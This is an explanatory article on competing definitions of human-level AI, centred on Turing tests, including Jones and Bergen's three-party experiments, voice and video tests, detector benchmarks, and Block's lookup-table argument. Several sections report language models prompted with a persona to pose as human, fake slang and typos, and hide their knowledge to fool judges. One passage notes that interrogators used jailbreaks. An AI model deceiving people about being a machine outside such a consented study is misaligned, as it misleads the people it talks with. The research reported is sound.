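# What Counts as Human-Level AI: Passing Imitation Tests or Broad Competence

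## Two meanings of human-level AI

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people by some stated standard. Researchers, companies and forecasters use several standards, so the phrase alone doesn't show which one a speaker means.

Whether the forecast "human-level AI by 2029", a date that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made famous, comes true could depend on what "human-level" means. Suppose that in December 2029 judges do no better than chance at telling a chatbot from a real person in typed conversations, but no company can leave the system in charge of its payroll for a month because it loses track of earlier corrections and pays people twice. The forecast would be right if "human-level" meant that judges can't tell the system from a person, but wrong if it meant that the system does most kinds of thinking about as well as people do. The reverse could also happen. A system might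 draft contracts, fix software and plan a warehouse as well as the staff who do that work now, yet judges could still identify it within a minute because it answers too fast and knows too much.

AI reaches human level on the imitation reading when judges cannot reliably tell it from a person, and on the broad-competence reading when it performs as well as people across many domains. Both ideas appear in a single paper from 1950.

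### Turing's game

The British mathematician Alan Turing began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" He almost immediately replaced it with a question about a game, because answering the original from the ordinary use of the words "machine" and "think" would mean running an opinion poll, which he thought absurd.

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing describes a game in which an interrogator puts typewritten questions to a man and a woman in another room and must work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing replaces the question "Can machines think?" by asking whether the interrogator would be wrong as often when the machine plays as when the man does. Later in the paper, Turing has a man play the other part. Most people now know this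 version as the Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine and must say which is the person.

The players type their answers so that physical appearance doesn't affect the result. Turing thought penalising a machine for its looks made no more sense than penalising a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The questions can cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and his sample exchange includes poetry, arithmetic and chess. The hidden player, now usually called the witness, declines to write a sonnet, then takes thirty seconds to do an addition and gets it wrong by 100, an error Turing doesn't comment on. Turing therefore cared about breadth, and he expected interrogators to test it because they were free to ask about almost anything.

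Turing also saw that a machine might think in a way quite unlike ours and lose the imitation game for that reason. A man who tried to pass for a computer would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, but nobody would conclude that he cannot think. Turing called this objection to the test "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine does come to play well.

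Turing's forecast was more modest than its reputation suggests. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Guessing gives a 50% chance, so the machine has to win only three games in ten. This is a lower standard than his own replacement question, which asked whether the machine would cause as many mistakes as the man does. The bar is also low in practice. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports that ELIZA, a simple rule-following chatbot from the 1960s, won 23% of its five-minute games of this kind.

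Turing gave a much later date for a harder contest. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts a BBC radio discussion from January 1952 in which he expected a machine to stand no chance for "at least 100 years" if the judges could ask whatever they liked. His date for the easier contest was around 2000, while this one was no earlier than 2052. The two predictions were about different contests, so he need not have changed his mind between them.

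Near the end of the 1950 paper, Turing expresses a wider hope that "machines will eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". This is the broad-competence meaning of human-level AI, and he gave no date for it.

### From imitation to breadth

Broad competence is now usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term's earliest known use is in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include running a mine and planning a battle. He did not require the machine to be conscious or to resemble a brain. He was worried about machines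 replacing people, which they could do without passing as human.

The term "AGI" spread from a book published in 2005. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing the book, which was about AI with broad abilities, and wanted a less provocative title than "Real AI". They rejected "strong AI", partly because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only after the book came out.

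This group defined its goal in contrast to "narrow AI", meaning programs that do one thing, such as chess or medical diagnosis, and it placed little value on imitation. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of that book, Pennachin and Goertzel call the Turing test sufficient for general intelligence but not necessary. They argue that it seems unreasonable to expect a program without a body to talk convincingly about ageing or having the flu, since people can't pass for a pocket calculator either.

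*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects further complaints about the imitation test. The test rewards seeming human, so a program does better if it fakes typing errors and hides how fast it does arithmetic. Results depend on the judges, and one judge mistook a person for a machine, thinking no human could know that much about Shakespeare. Machines in 2007 were so far from passing that the test gave researchers little guidance. This last complaint no longer applies, since some language models now pass short versions of the test, but the complaint about rewarding humanness still does.

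The measure that Legg and Hutter favoured, universal intelligence, takes breadth about as far as it can go. Write π for the agent under test and μ for an environment: any computable world that returns observations and rewards for the agent's actions. The agent's score is a sum over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

Here V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent π can expect in the environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. Each extra binary digit in that program halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most, but an agent needs to do well in many environments to score highly. No algorithm can calculate K in general, so a practical test would have to substitute another measure of complexity and use a sample of environments. The formula doesn't refer to humans, which Legg and Hutter considered a merit because they wanted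 a scale that wasn't biased towards our species. As a result, "human-level" has no place on the scale until somebody measures people on it.

### Four combinations

Since a machine can meet either standard without the other, there are four cases to keep apart.

| | Judges cannot tell it from a person | Judges can tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches people across many domains** | A remote colleague who does every part of an office job for a year and turns out to be software | An assistant that does the same job equally well, but replies in two seconds and never pretends to be human |
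| **Does not** | A chatbot that keeps up five minutes of small talk as a shy young person and could not do the job | A pocket calculator, or ELIZA |

A change of instructions can be enough to make a machine much more likely to pass as human. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators took OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when its instructions described a young, introverted character who uses slang, and 36% of the time without the character. The character changed the model's manner but not its knowledge. Some of the interrogators' most accurate verdicts were based on something that the human or machine being questioned didn't know, so a well-informed machine has to pretend not to know things.

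In a short chat, then, extra competence can make a machine less likely to pass. This probably stops being true as the questioning gets longer and harder. A judge who could spend a week setting real work would catch the chatbot in the lower left of the table, and the same machines would begin to count as human-level under both readings. Turing's later date is consistent with this.

### What a breadth standard has to settle

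An imitation test compares the machine with a particular human, the other witness. For a breadth standard, someone has to choose which humans to compare it with, and this is the most disputed choice of all. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human" gives no fixed point of comparison, so "human-level" is a sociological comparison and no basis for a theory. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds that human cognition is not general in the first place. These are serious problems for someone who wants to prove theorems about general intelligence, but a forecaster can use a sociological comparison as long as the forecast specifies which people it means. For example, a system may overtake an ordinary adult at tax law years before it overtakes a tax lawyer, and it may overtake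 the best tax lawyer in the country later still.

Published standards differ on which human a machine should be compared with. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. A scale by Morris and colleagues, reviewed in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), has a level called "Emerging" for systems equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four professors at the University of California San Diego, compare machines with individual people. According to Erika Johnson's account of their argument for the university, they point out that nobody knows everything or can solve every problem, so a machine need not either. They hold that language models already have general intelligence by that standard.

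The range of domains a system covers is separate from its level of skill. The science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose scheme also appears in *Defining AI Agents*, grade generality in five steps, from mastery of one specialty, such as a single game, to the whole suite of human cognitive tasks. The step just below the top requires only a majority of domains. The gap between these two steps is large, because one persistent weakness keeps a system from covering all domains but hardly affects whether it covers most of them. Whoever claims that a system is human-level usually also picks the tasks, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the claimant can widen or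 narrow the set after the results are in. A fixed list helps, but Legg and Hutter warned that a collection of special-purpose routines might earn a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else.

Reliability matters more than it first seems to because errors accumulate over the steps of a job. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a ten-step job without a mistake only about 60% of the time. It could match a person on a test of single steps and still be unreliable on whole jobs. People make mistakes too, and Chen and colleagues object to critics who demand perfection from machines but not from people. The fair target would be the human error rate on the same job, which would have to be measured.

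The remaining choice is whether the machine needs a body. Turing did not require one, and neither do Chen and colleagues, who cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthetic speech. Standards based on work are less clear. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which does not specify whether physical work such as plumbing counts.

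### The parts of a forecast

A usable forecast names an event and gives resolution criteria, which are written conditions for deciding whether and when the event has happened. Turing's prediction for about 2000 largely meets this standard. He predicted that computers would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. In the same passage, he also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, but he gave no criteria for this. The obvious way to check it would be an opinion poll, which he had rejected a few pages earlier as a way to settle whether machines can think.

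Turing wrote "I believe" and gave no probability. A fuller forecast spreads probability over time. For example, a forecaster might give human-level AI, on a stated standard, a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, 50% by 2036 and 80% by 2060, with the other 20% for later or never. The median date is 2036, the point by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. This forecaster can consistently call arrival by 2029 possible without expecting it. A second forecaster might give 45% by 2029 and the same 50% by 2036. A headline that reported only the medians would make the two seem to agree, although the second thinks arrival by 2029 is more than four times as likely as the first does. Medians for different standards are also not directly comparable. The first forecaster could consistently believe that AI has already passed a five-minute imitation test and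 that the median date for broad competence at the level of skilled workers is 2036.

Someone also has to apply the criteria. In the 1952 broadcast, Turing replaced his single interrogator with a jury. According to the introduction to the published text, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), each jury must judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the hidden party really is a man. These rules guard against one gullible judge and against a judge who answers "machine" every time. Breadth standards seldom specify the judging so precisely, even when money depends on the result. Microsoft holds certain rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and in October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of experts must verify any such declaration, as Scientific American reported. If the panel works from the one-sentence definition in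 OpenAI's charter, it will have to decide for itself which jobs to test, which workers to compare the system with and what success rate to require.

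## The Turing tests that language models have passed

By one version of the imitation standard, machines have already reached human level. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran games in which judges picked a language model as the human more often than they picked the person it was playing against. Critics had disputed earlier claims of a pass over the length of the chat, the character the program played and the score that counted as a win, and all three matter for the new result too.

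### Earlier claims

*The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) traces attempts at the test back to 1972, when physicians read transcripts and tried to tell whether each came from a person or a program called PARRY. The physicians found this hard, but they couldn't ask their own questions, and PARRY imitated a paranoid patient, so its odd answers could be attributed to paranoia. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, at first restricted judges to a single topic chosen by the hidden person or program.

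The best-known claim came in 2014, when the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at a competition marking sixty years since Turing's death. The chatbot had convinced 33% of its judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. The organisers based their standard on Turing's prediction that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that Turing had offered this as a forecast, not as a rule for scoring the game.

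Goostman's character was the other problem. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, so judges could put its weak English and patchy knowledge down to age and nationality. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls asking it whether it read The New Yorker, to which it answered that it read so many books it couldn't remember which. Marcus cites an earlier analysis that lists the program's ploys, such as changing the subject, asking a question back and making a joke. A score of 33% is also less impressive than it sounds, given that ELIZA won 27% of its games against people recruited online in Jones and Bergen's later experiment.

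Language models came closer to passing in 2024, in a simpler game where the judge talks to one hidden party at a time. Temtsin and colleagues report that interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of those conversations, but they judged real people to be human 67% of the time, so the model still seemed less human. A judge who is inclined to call everybody human can also raise the machine's score in this kind of game without having been fooled. The three-party Turing test, in which the judge questions a person and a machine together, avoids this problem because every vote for the machine is a vote against a human.

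### The five-minute games

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes the experiment in full. The journal PNAS published it in May 2026, a little over a year after the preprint. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego, then repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds in random order, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness.

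The interrogator chatted with both witnesses on a split screen, and neither witness could see the other's conversation. After five minutes at most, the interrogator said which witness was human, how confident they were and why. The analysis covers 1,023 games. The median conversation had eight messages, so a typical interrogator decided after sending each witness about four.

Four systems played the machine: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and ELIZA. Every language model got a basic prompt that said it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, along with the rules of the game and some recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also got a persona prompt that told them to play a young introvert who used slang. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven models beforehand and kept the ones that worked best.

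Each participant took four turns as interrogator, meeting GPT-4.5 with the persona once, Llama with the persona once, one of those two models without the persona, and either ELIZA or GPT-4o. Within these limits, the assignment was random. The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human.

| Machine witness | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
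|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 72.8% (185 of 254) |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56.3% (139 of 247) |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38.2% (47 of 123) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% | 42.1% | 35.5% (50 of 141) |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23.3% (31 of 133) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21.6% (27 of 125) |

The widely quoted 73% win rate for GPT-4.5 combines the two groups. The model won 74 of 107 games against students and 111 of 147 against Prolific participants, or 185 of 254 in total. With that many games, the sampling error is between five and six percentage points either way, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference from 50%.

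### Why ELIZA was there

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if interrogators did no better than chance at picking out the human. A pass is awkward to establish this way because the evidence for it is a null result, a failure to find a difference. If judges ignored the conversations and tossed a coin, every machine would win about 50% of the time and pass.

ELIZA provides a check on whether the judges were guessing. It is a crude program that attentive judges should usually catch. Judges caught it in 77% of its games, so they can't all have been guessing. But if some judges tossed coins and the others always caught ELIZA, its 23% win rate would mean that nearly half of the verdicts were coin tosses. The true share was probably lower, because many of the people who chose ELIZA gave a reason. One thought it too sarcastic to be a machine, and another doubted that an AI would be so rude.

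Careless judging cannot explain the 73% win rate of GPT-4.5 with the persona, because it pulls a win rate towards 50%. Llama's 56% is less secure. It combines a clear win online with 45% among the students, and inattentive judges would also produce a figure close to 50%.

The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, both models did significantly worse than chance against students, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Both models still won more than 30% of their games overall without the persona, so they would have passed by the standard that the Reading organisers used in 2014. Whether GPT-4.5 passes without the persona therefore depends on whether the threshold is chance or 30%, and Turing's paper contains support for both.

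### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes may be too short for a judge to find a model's weak points. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and made every game last a full fifteen minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games (89 of 150), Llama 56% (84 of 151) and ELIZA 17% (16 of 95). Both language models passed, although GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant.

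The fall from 73% to 59% can't be attributed to extra time alone, since the model had changed too. Llama and ELIZA give a fairer comparison. Among Prolific participants, Llama's win rate fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, but both are what one would expect if time helps the judge. The five-minute data also suggests this, since interrogators were more accurate against Llama in the games that lasted longer. A longer test may well be harder for the machine, and these experiments were much shorter than the two-hour interviews in Ray Kurzweil's wager with Mitchell Kapor.

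### What the judges asked

Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, whereas Turing had imagined them asking about sonnets, sums and chess. They asked about things like the witness's day or job in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and asked whether the witness was human in 19%.

Interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model drop its instructions. They were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Models are trained on a great deal of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can easily produce more of it. However, few people tried bizarre messages or jailbreaks, and those who did may have been better judges. Jones and Bergen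 leave open whether the strategies themselves help.

The students did better than the online group with nearly every kind of question. Sharing a campus may have helped, since they could ask about its slang or where to get lunch. They still chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over a fellow student in 69% of games.

Ignorance was one of the best signs that a witness was human. Suppose a judge asks for the boiling point of mercury, which perhaps one person in twenty could give from memory and almost any large language model can. A correct answer is about twenty times as likely to come from the model as from the person, while "no idea lol" strongly suggests a person. The model has to hide its knowledge selectively, though, because a witness who knew nothing would also seem odd. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen attributes the models' success to humanlike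 mistakes rather than displays of knowledge.

### Stricter versions of the game

Temtsin and colleagues got almost the opposite result with GPT-4-Turbo, an older model. To follow the 1950 paper as closely as they could, they set no time limit and used Turing's own comparison, the game in which a man poses as a woman. They ran 37 games of each kind at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. GPT-4-Turbo failed by a wide margin on that comparison, since interrogators identified the computer in 36 of its games but the man in only 16 of his.

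In this experiment, interrogators in the man-and-woman game did about as well as they would have by guessing. This result supports Jones and Bergen, because it makes a 50% win rate a fair substitute for Turing's comparison. Temtsin and colleagues recommend the substitute because it takes fewer resources.

They also stress the lack of a time limit, but time probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. Their computer games lasted 14 minutes on average, about the same as Jones and Bergen's longer ones, and they found no significant link between how long a game lasted and how accurate the verdict was. The model and its instructions are more likely causes. The prompt told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student and make frequent grammatical errors, but it also asked for formal language in answers of up to two sentences, and few people chat like that. Without a persona, even GPT-4o won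 barely a fifth of its games in San Diego.

*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) compared a simple and an enhanced version of the test using the same model. In the simple version, a judge had two minutes in a single chat window, and the partner was always an AI. In the enhanced version, the judge had five minutes with a person and an AI side by side. Participants first took a short quiz on the instructions, and both humans earned a 50-cent bonus if the judge chose correctly. Judges' accuracy rose from 68% in the simple version to 93% in the enhanced version when the model had no special instructions, and from 44% to 71% when a prompt told it to act like a person.

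These are large effects, but each figure comes from only 29 to 41 games. Several things also changed at once, so nobody can tell whether the time, the direct comparison or the money made the difference. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, was much smaller than the Llama that Jones and Bergen used, with about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training) against 405 billion. It still won 9 of its 31 enhanced games with the prompt.

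Rahimov and colleagues also criticise Jones and Bergen's design. Participants switched between judging and being judged, which might have confused them. They also played many rounds and earned nothing extra for a correct verdict. These complaints are reasonable, especially the one about the missing reward, since people who chat for a flat fee may not try very hard. Rahimov and colleagues are much less convincing when they claim that a win rate above 50% proves an experiment faulty because no machine can be more human than a human. People differ in how human they seem in a text chat, so if two people competed as witnesses, one might well win most of the time. A machine can have the same advantage over the average person. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had received the same instruction to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

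A Finnish experiment extends the result to a newer model and another language. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party test with ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026. They predicted that it would fail because models train on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. But the model passed, and of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Many judges treated colloquial Finnish as proof of a human author, and those who relied on language were wrong more often than right.

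The Finnish test was less demanding than its length suggests. Its games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, longer than those in San Diego, but each participant judged one game while answering questions in another, and the median judge asked only five questions. The sample is so small that judges with a true accuracy of about two in three could have produced these results. The test also didn't include ELIZA for comparison, so a sceptic can still say that the judges were poor.

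The study is small, but it is interesting because Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own prompt rather than writing a persona for it. They gave it the description of the experiment that the human players received, asked it to write a suitable prompt, and added only a rule that kept its answers about as long as the human's. Bergen had said that earlier models could appear humanlike but perhaps couldn't work out what that would take, whereas ChatGPT 5.2 worked it out well enough for this test.

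Judges with special knowledge might be harder to fool. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model could use the slang and state the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Jones and Bergen suggest that future experiments try judges who are experts in AI or psychology, rewards for accuracy, practice with feedback, and games of an hour or more. Any of these could lower a model's win rate. Anyone forecasting the result of an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to expose the machine and the human witnesses try hard to prove they are human, would have to specify which of them the test includes.

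### Speech and video

Turing wanted the conversation typed because typing hides a lot, but people who speak of a machine that passes for human may have a phone call in mind, and machines have done much worse in spoken conversation. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested nine systems that take in speech and answer in speech, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Twenty-eight volunteers recorded conversations with them, most lasting 20 to 60 seconds. Then 397 people listened to recordings online and judged whether the second speaker was a human or a machine, giving 2,968 verdicts.

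Listeners took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems scored this low even though the researchers had told some of them to play a human role and had thrown out recordings in which a system said it was an AI. Raters scored the systems near human level for logic and for remembering earlier remarks. But listeners could recognize them by their regular rhythm, flat or misplaced stress, and lack of the "ums", hedges and breaths of ordinary speech.

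This test was easier than the text games in one respect, because listeners heard a finished recording and couldn't ask questions. A system that fails it would presumably do no better against someone free to interrupt. But the recordings date from 2025, and companies have been working on these faults. According to *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026), from the Shanghai news outlet 上观新闻, the American company Tavus tested its new video model on 54 people in October 2026. After one-minute video calls, 26 of them believed they had spoken to a real person, compared with 2.4% for the company's previous system. Tavus calls this the first pass of a "video Turing test". That claim treats 48% as equal to chance, which makes sense when a judge must choose between a person and a machine. When judges meet only one at a time, it is better to compare the result with how often people accept a real human, which was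 70% or more in Li and colleagues' study.

### Software as the judge

People could not reliably identify the machine in Jones and Bergen's games, but software can often identify it from the transcripts. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) turned 557 of those games into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. Each task is to read the two conversations from one game and say which had a human witness. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right 89% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 76%. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of the same games.

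The persona prompt fooled the language models almost as often as it fooled people. When the machine had no persona, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the human conversation 96% of the time and GPT-5.5 picked it 93% of the time. With the persona, their accuracy fell to 59% and 58%, while the human interrogators' fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy stayed steady. Like other detectors of its kind, it relies on how predictable each word is from the words before it, since text from a language model tends to be more predictable than text from a person. A persona changes the style of the messages but evidently leaves enough of this pattern for GPTZero to detect. GPTZero identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, because ELIZA's canned replies don't look like a language model's output, whereas both language models identified it every time.

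Hager and colleagues caution that the best detectors were released after the models they judged and may have been trained on similar text, so they might do worse against newer systems. Some AI models are also poor judges. Several smaller models in the benchmark scored no better than chance, and Rachit Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports an experiment in which seven chatbots acting as judges identified only three AI participants across 98 tests.

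GPT-4.5 still passed, because Turing's interrogator is a person and the imitation reading usually concerns what people can tell. But a commercial program can pick out its messages nine times in ten, so calling it "indistinguishable from a human" is too strong without adding that the judges were lay people with a few minutes and no tools.

### Persona tricks and humanlikeness

Marcus thinks the 2025 result deserves about as much respect as Goostman's. He argues that the test measures human gullibility and that the models won by playing a character, as Goostman did. He says that without the persona "ChatGPT" lost to ELIZA. This exaggerates slightly, since GPT-4o won 27 of 125 games and ELIZA 31 of 133, which is practically a draw. Even a draw with a program from the 1960s is a poor result for a modern model. Marcus also argues that a model that fools many people for a few minutes might not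 fool a trained judge for hours. Jones and Bergen's experiments don't test this, because nobody trained their judges and no game lasted more than fifteen minutes.

Jones and Bergen defend giving the model a persona. Every machine needs instructions of some kind, and ELIZA's behaviour comes from rules that a person wrote. A language model with no instructions would fail trivially because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same manner into a model so that it needed no prompt. In a three-party game, the machine has to seem more human than the real person in the other window, so appearing plausible isn't enough and excuses like Goostman's would help less.

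This reply answers the charge that the persona was cheating, but it doesn't show that the win had much to do with intelligence, and Jones and Bergen don't say that it did. They suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness, specifically how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human and departs from the interrogator's idea of an AI. In 1950 intelligence and humanlikeness were hard to separate, since a machine that couldn't reason or hold a conversation would never have seemed human. Once machines could do sums and recall facts better than people, those abilities stopped being evidence of humanity, and interrogators turned to slang, warmth and typing errors. On this view, GPT-4.5 could beat real people because it matched how interrogators expected a person to sound and many of the real people did not.

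A much larger project supports the same conclusion. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on six tasks, including conversation, captioning pictures and estimating colours, through 72,191 short tests with human and AI judges. The project's preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022), found hardly any correlation between how well a system imitated people and how well it scored on ordinary measures of performance. If that holds generally, a model passing an imitation test should barely change anyone's estimate of when AI will match people across most kinds of work.

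A forecaster who defined human-level AI as passing a five-minute typed chat with lay judges and a persona prompt can say it had arrived by March 2025, when Jones and Bergen released their results. Jones and Bergen's systems did not meet that standard without the persona, and neither did the systems Li and colleagues tested in speech. Even the March 2025 date may not be permanent, because Jones and Bergen expect results to shift as people revise their ideas about machines. In Li and colleagues' speech test, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time and the least familiar 64%, though Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of familiarity in text. Once enough people learn that slang and a few typos are easy to fake, the prompt that won 73% of games in 2025 could start to lose, and the same model would no longer be human-level by the standard it once met.

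## A machine that looks up stored conversations, and what passing proves

Passing a five-minute chat test is weak evidence about what else a machine can do. A harder test would be better evidence, but philosophers disagree about whether any conversation, however long, could settle the matter. The best-known argument that none could is in Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which describes a machine that would converse sensibly for an hour without understanding anything.

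### Block's machine

Block starts with every conversation that two people could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words and people type at a finite speed, so the number of these conversations is enormous but finite. A team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might base them on how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. The machine stores all the conversations the team keeps.

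The interrogator begins the test by typing a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator replies with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way, only matching text, until the hour is up.

Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man seems brilliant until somebody finds out his method. Block infers that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, as well as on the behaviour itself. He thinks Martians with mental machinery quite different from ours could be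 intelligent, but that a machine that only echoes other people's thinking is not.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, traces the idea to a remark that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy made in 1956. Block later worked it out in full.

Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, which is not the same as human-level ability. Someone who defines human-level AI by what a machine can do may not care how the machine does it. If the stored conversations included drafting contracts and fixing software, the machine's output would be as useful as a person's for as long as the conversations lasted. But a forecaster should still worry about what happens after that, because Block's machine would have nothing left to say, whereas a person who talks sensibly for an hour can almost certainly do so for another.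 Passing the test is evidence of abilities the test didn't cover only if the machine isn't looking up its answers in stored conversations.

### How fast the table grows

Block also describes a version of the machine that needs less storage. It stores one reply to each thing the interrogator might say at each point, so the size of its table depends only on the interrogator's side of the conversation.

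Shieber uses an estimate that each word of ordinary English carries about five bits of information. If the same is true of the words the interrogator types, each word is equivalent to a choice among 32 equally likely options, so the lookup table needs about 32^n replies to cover n words of questioning. This agrees with an older estimate by the psychologist George Miller, which Block cites, that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, since 32^20 is also about 10^30. The table below gives the number of stored replies, to the nearest power of ten, for a typist and for someone who talks without pausing.

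| Interrogator's pace | Five-minute test | Two-hour test |
|---|---|---|
| Types 20 words a minute | 10^151 (100 words) | 10^3,612 (2,400 words) |
| Speaks 200 words a minute | 10^1,505 (1,000 words) | 10^36,124 (24,000 words) |

Shieber estimates that the universe can hold about 10^120 bits of information. Even if each reply took up only one bit, the smallest of these tables would need more than 10^30 times that many bits.

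These figures are also underestimates, because they count only fairly predictable English. The machine needs a reply to any message, including the strings of random letters that some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators typed. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) estimates that an interrogator who can type up to 500 characters of mostly common words has more than 10^367 possible messages for a single turn.

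### Shieber's reply

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing a test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. To rule the machine out, he adds the condition that a system must produce sensible replies without needing a memory that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block would say that a conversation can't reveal how much memory a system uses. Shieber answers that it can, given a limit on how much memory any physical object could have, because the machine would need more than that limit to handle a long enough conversation. To be safe, he raises his estimate of the universe's memory capacity from 10^120 bits to 10^200. Even then, the machine would exceed the limit with a conversation of about 140 words, which takes less than a minute to speak.

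Shieber's later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), lowers the limit by accounting for the speed of light. A bigger memory takes up more space, so parts of it are too far away to return an answer in time. With one bit in every Planck volume, a unit of space vastly smaller than an atom, Shieber finds that a memorising machine could keep up a conversation for about 27 seconds, or some 90 words at the speaking rate he uses. With a more reasonable trillion bits per cubic centimetre and a store one mile in radius, it would last less than six seconds, or about 19 words.

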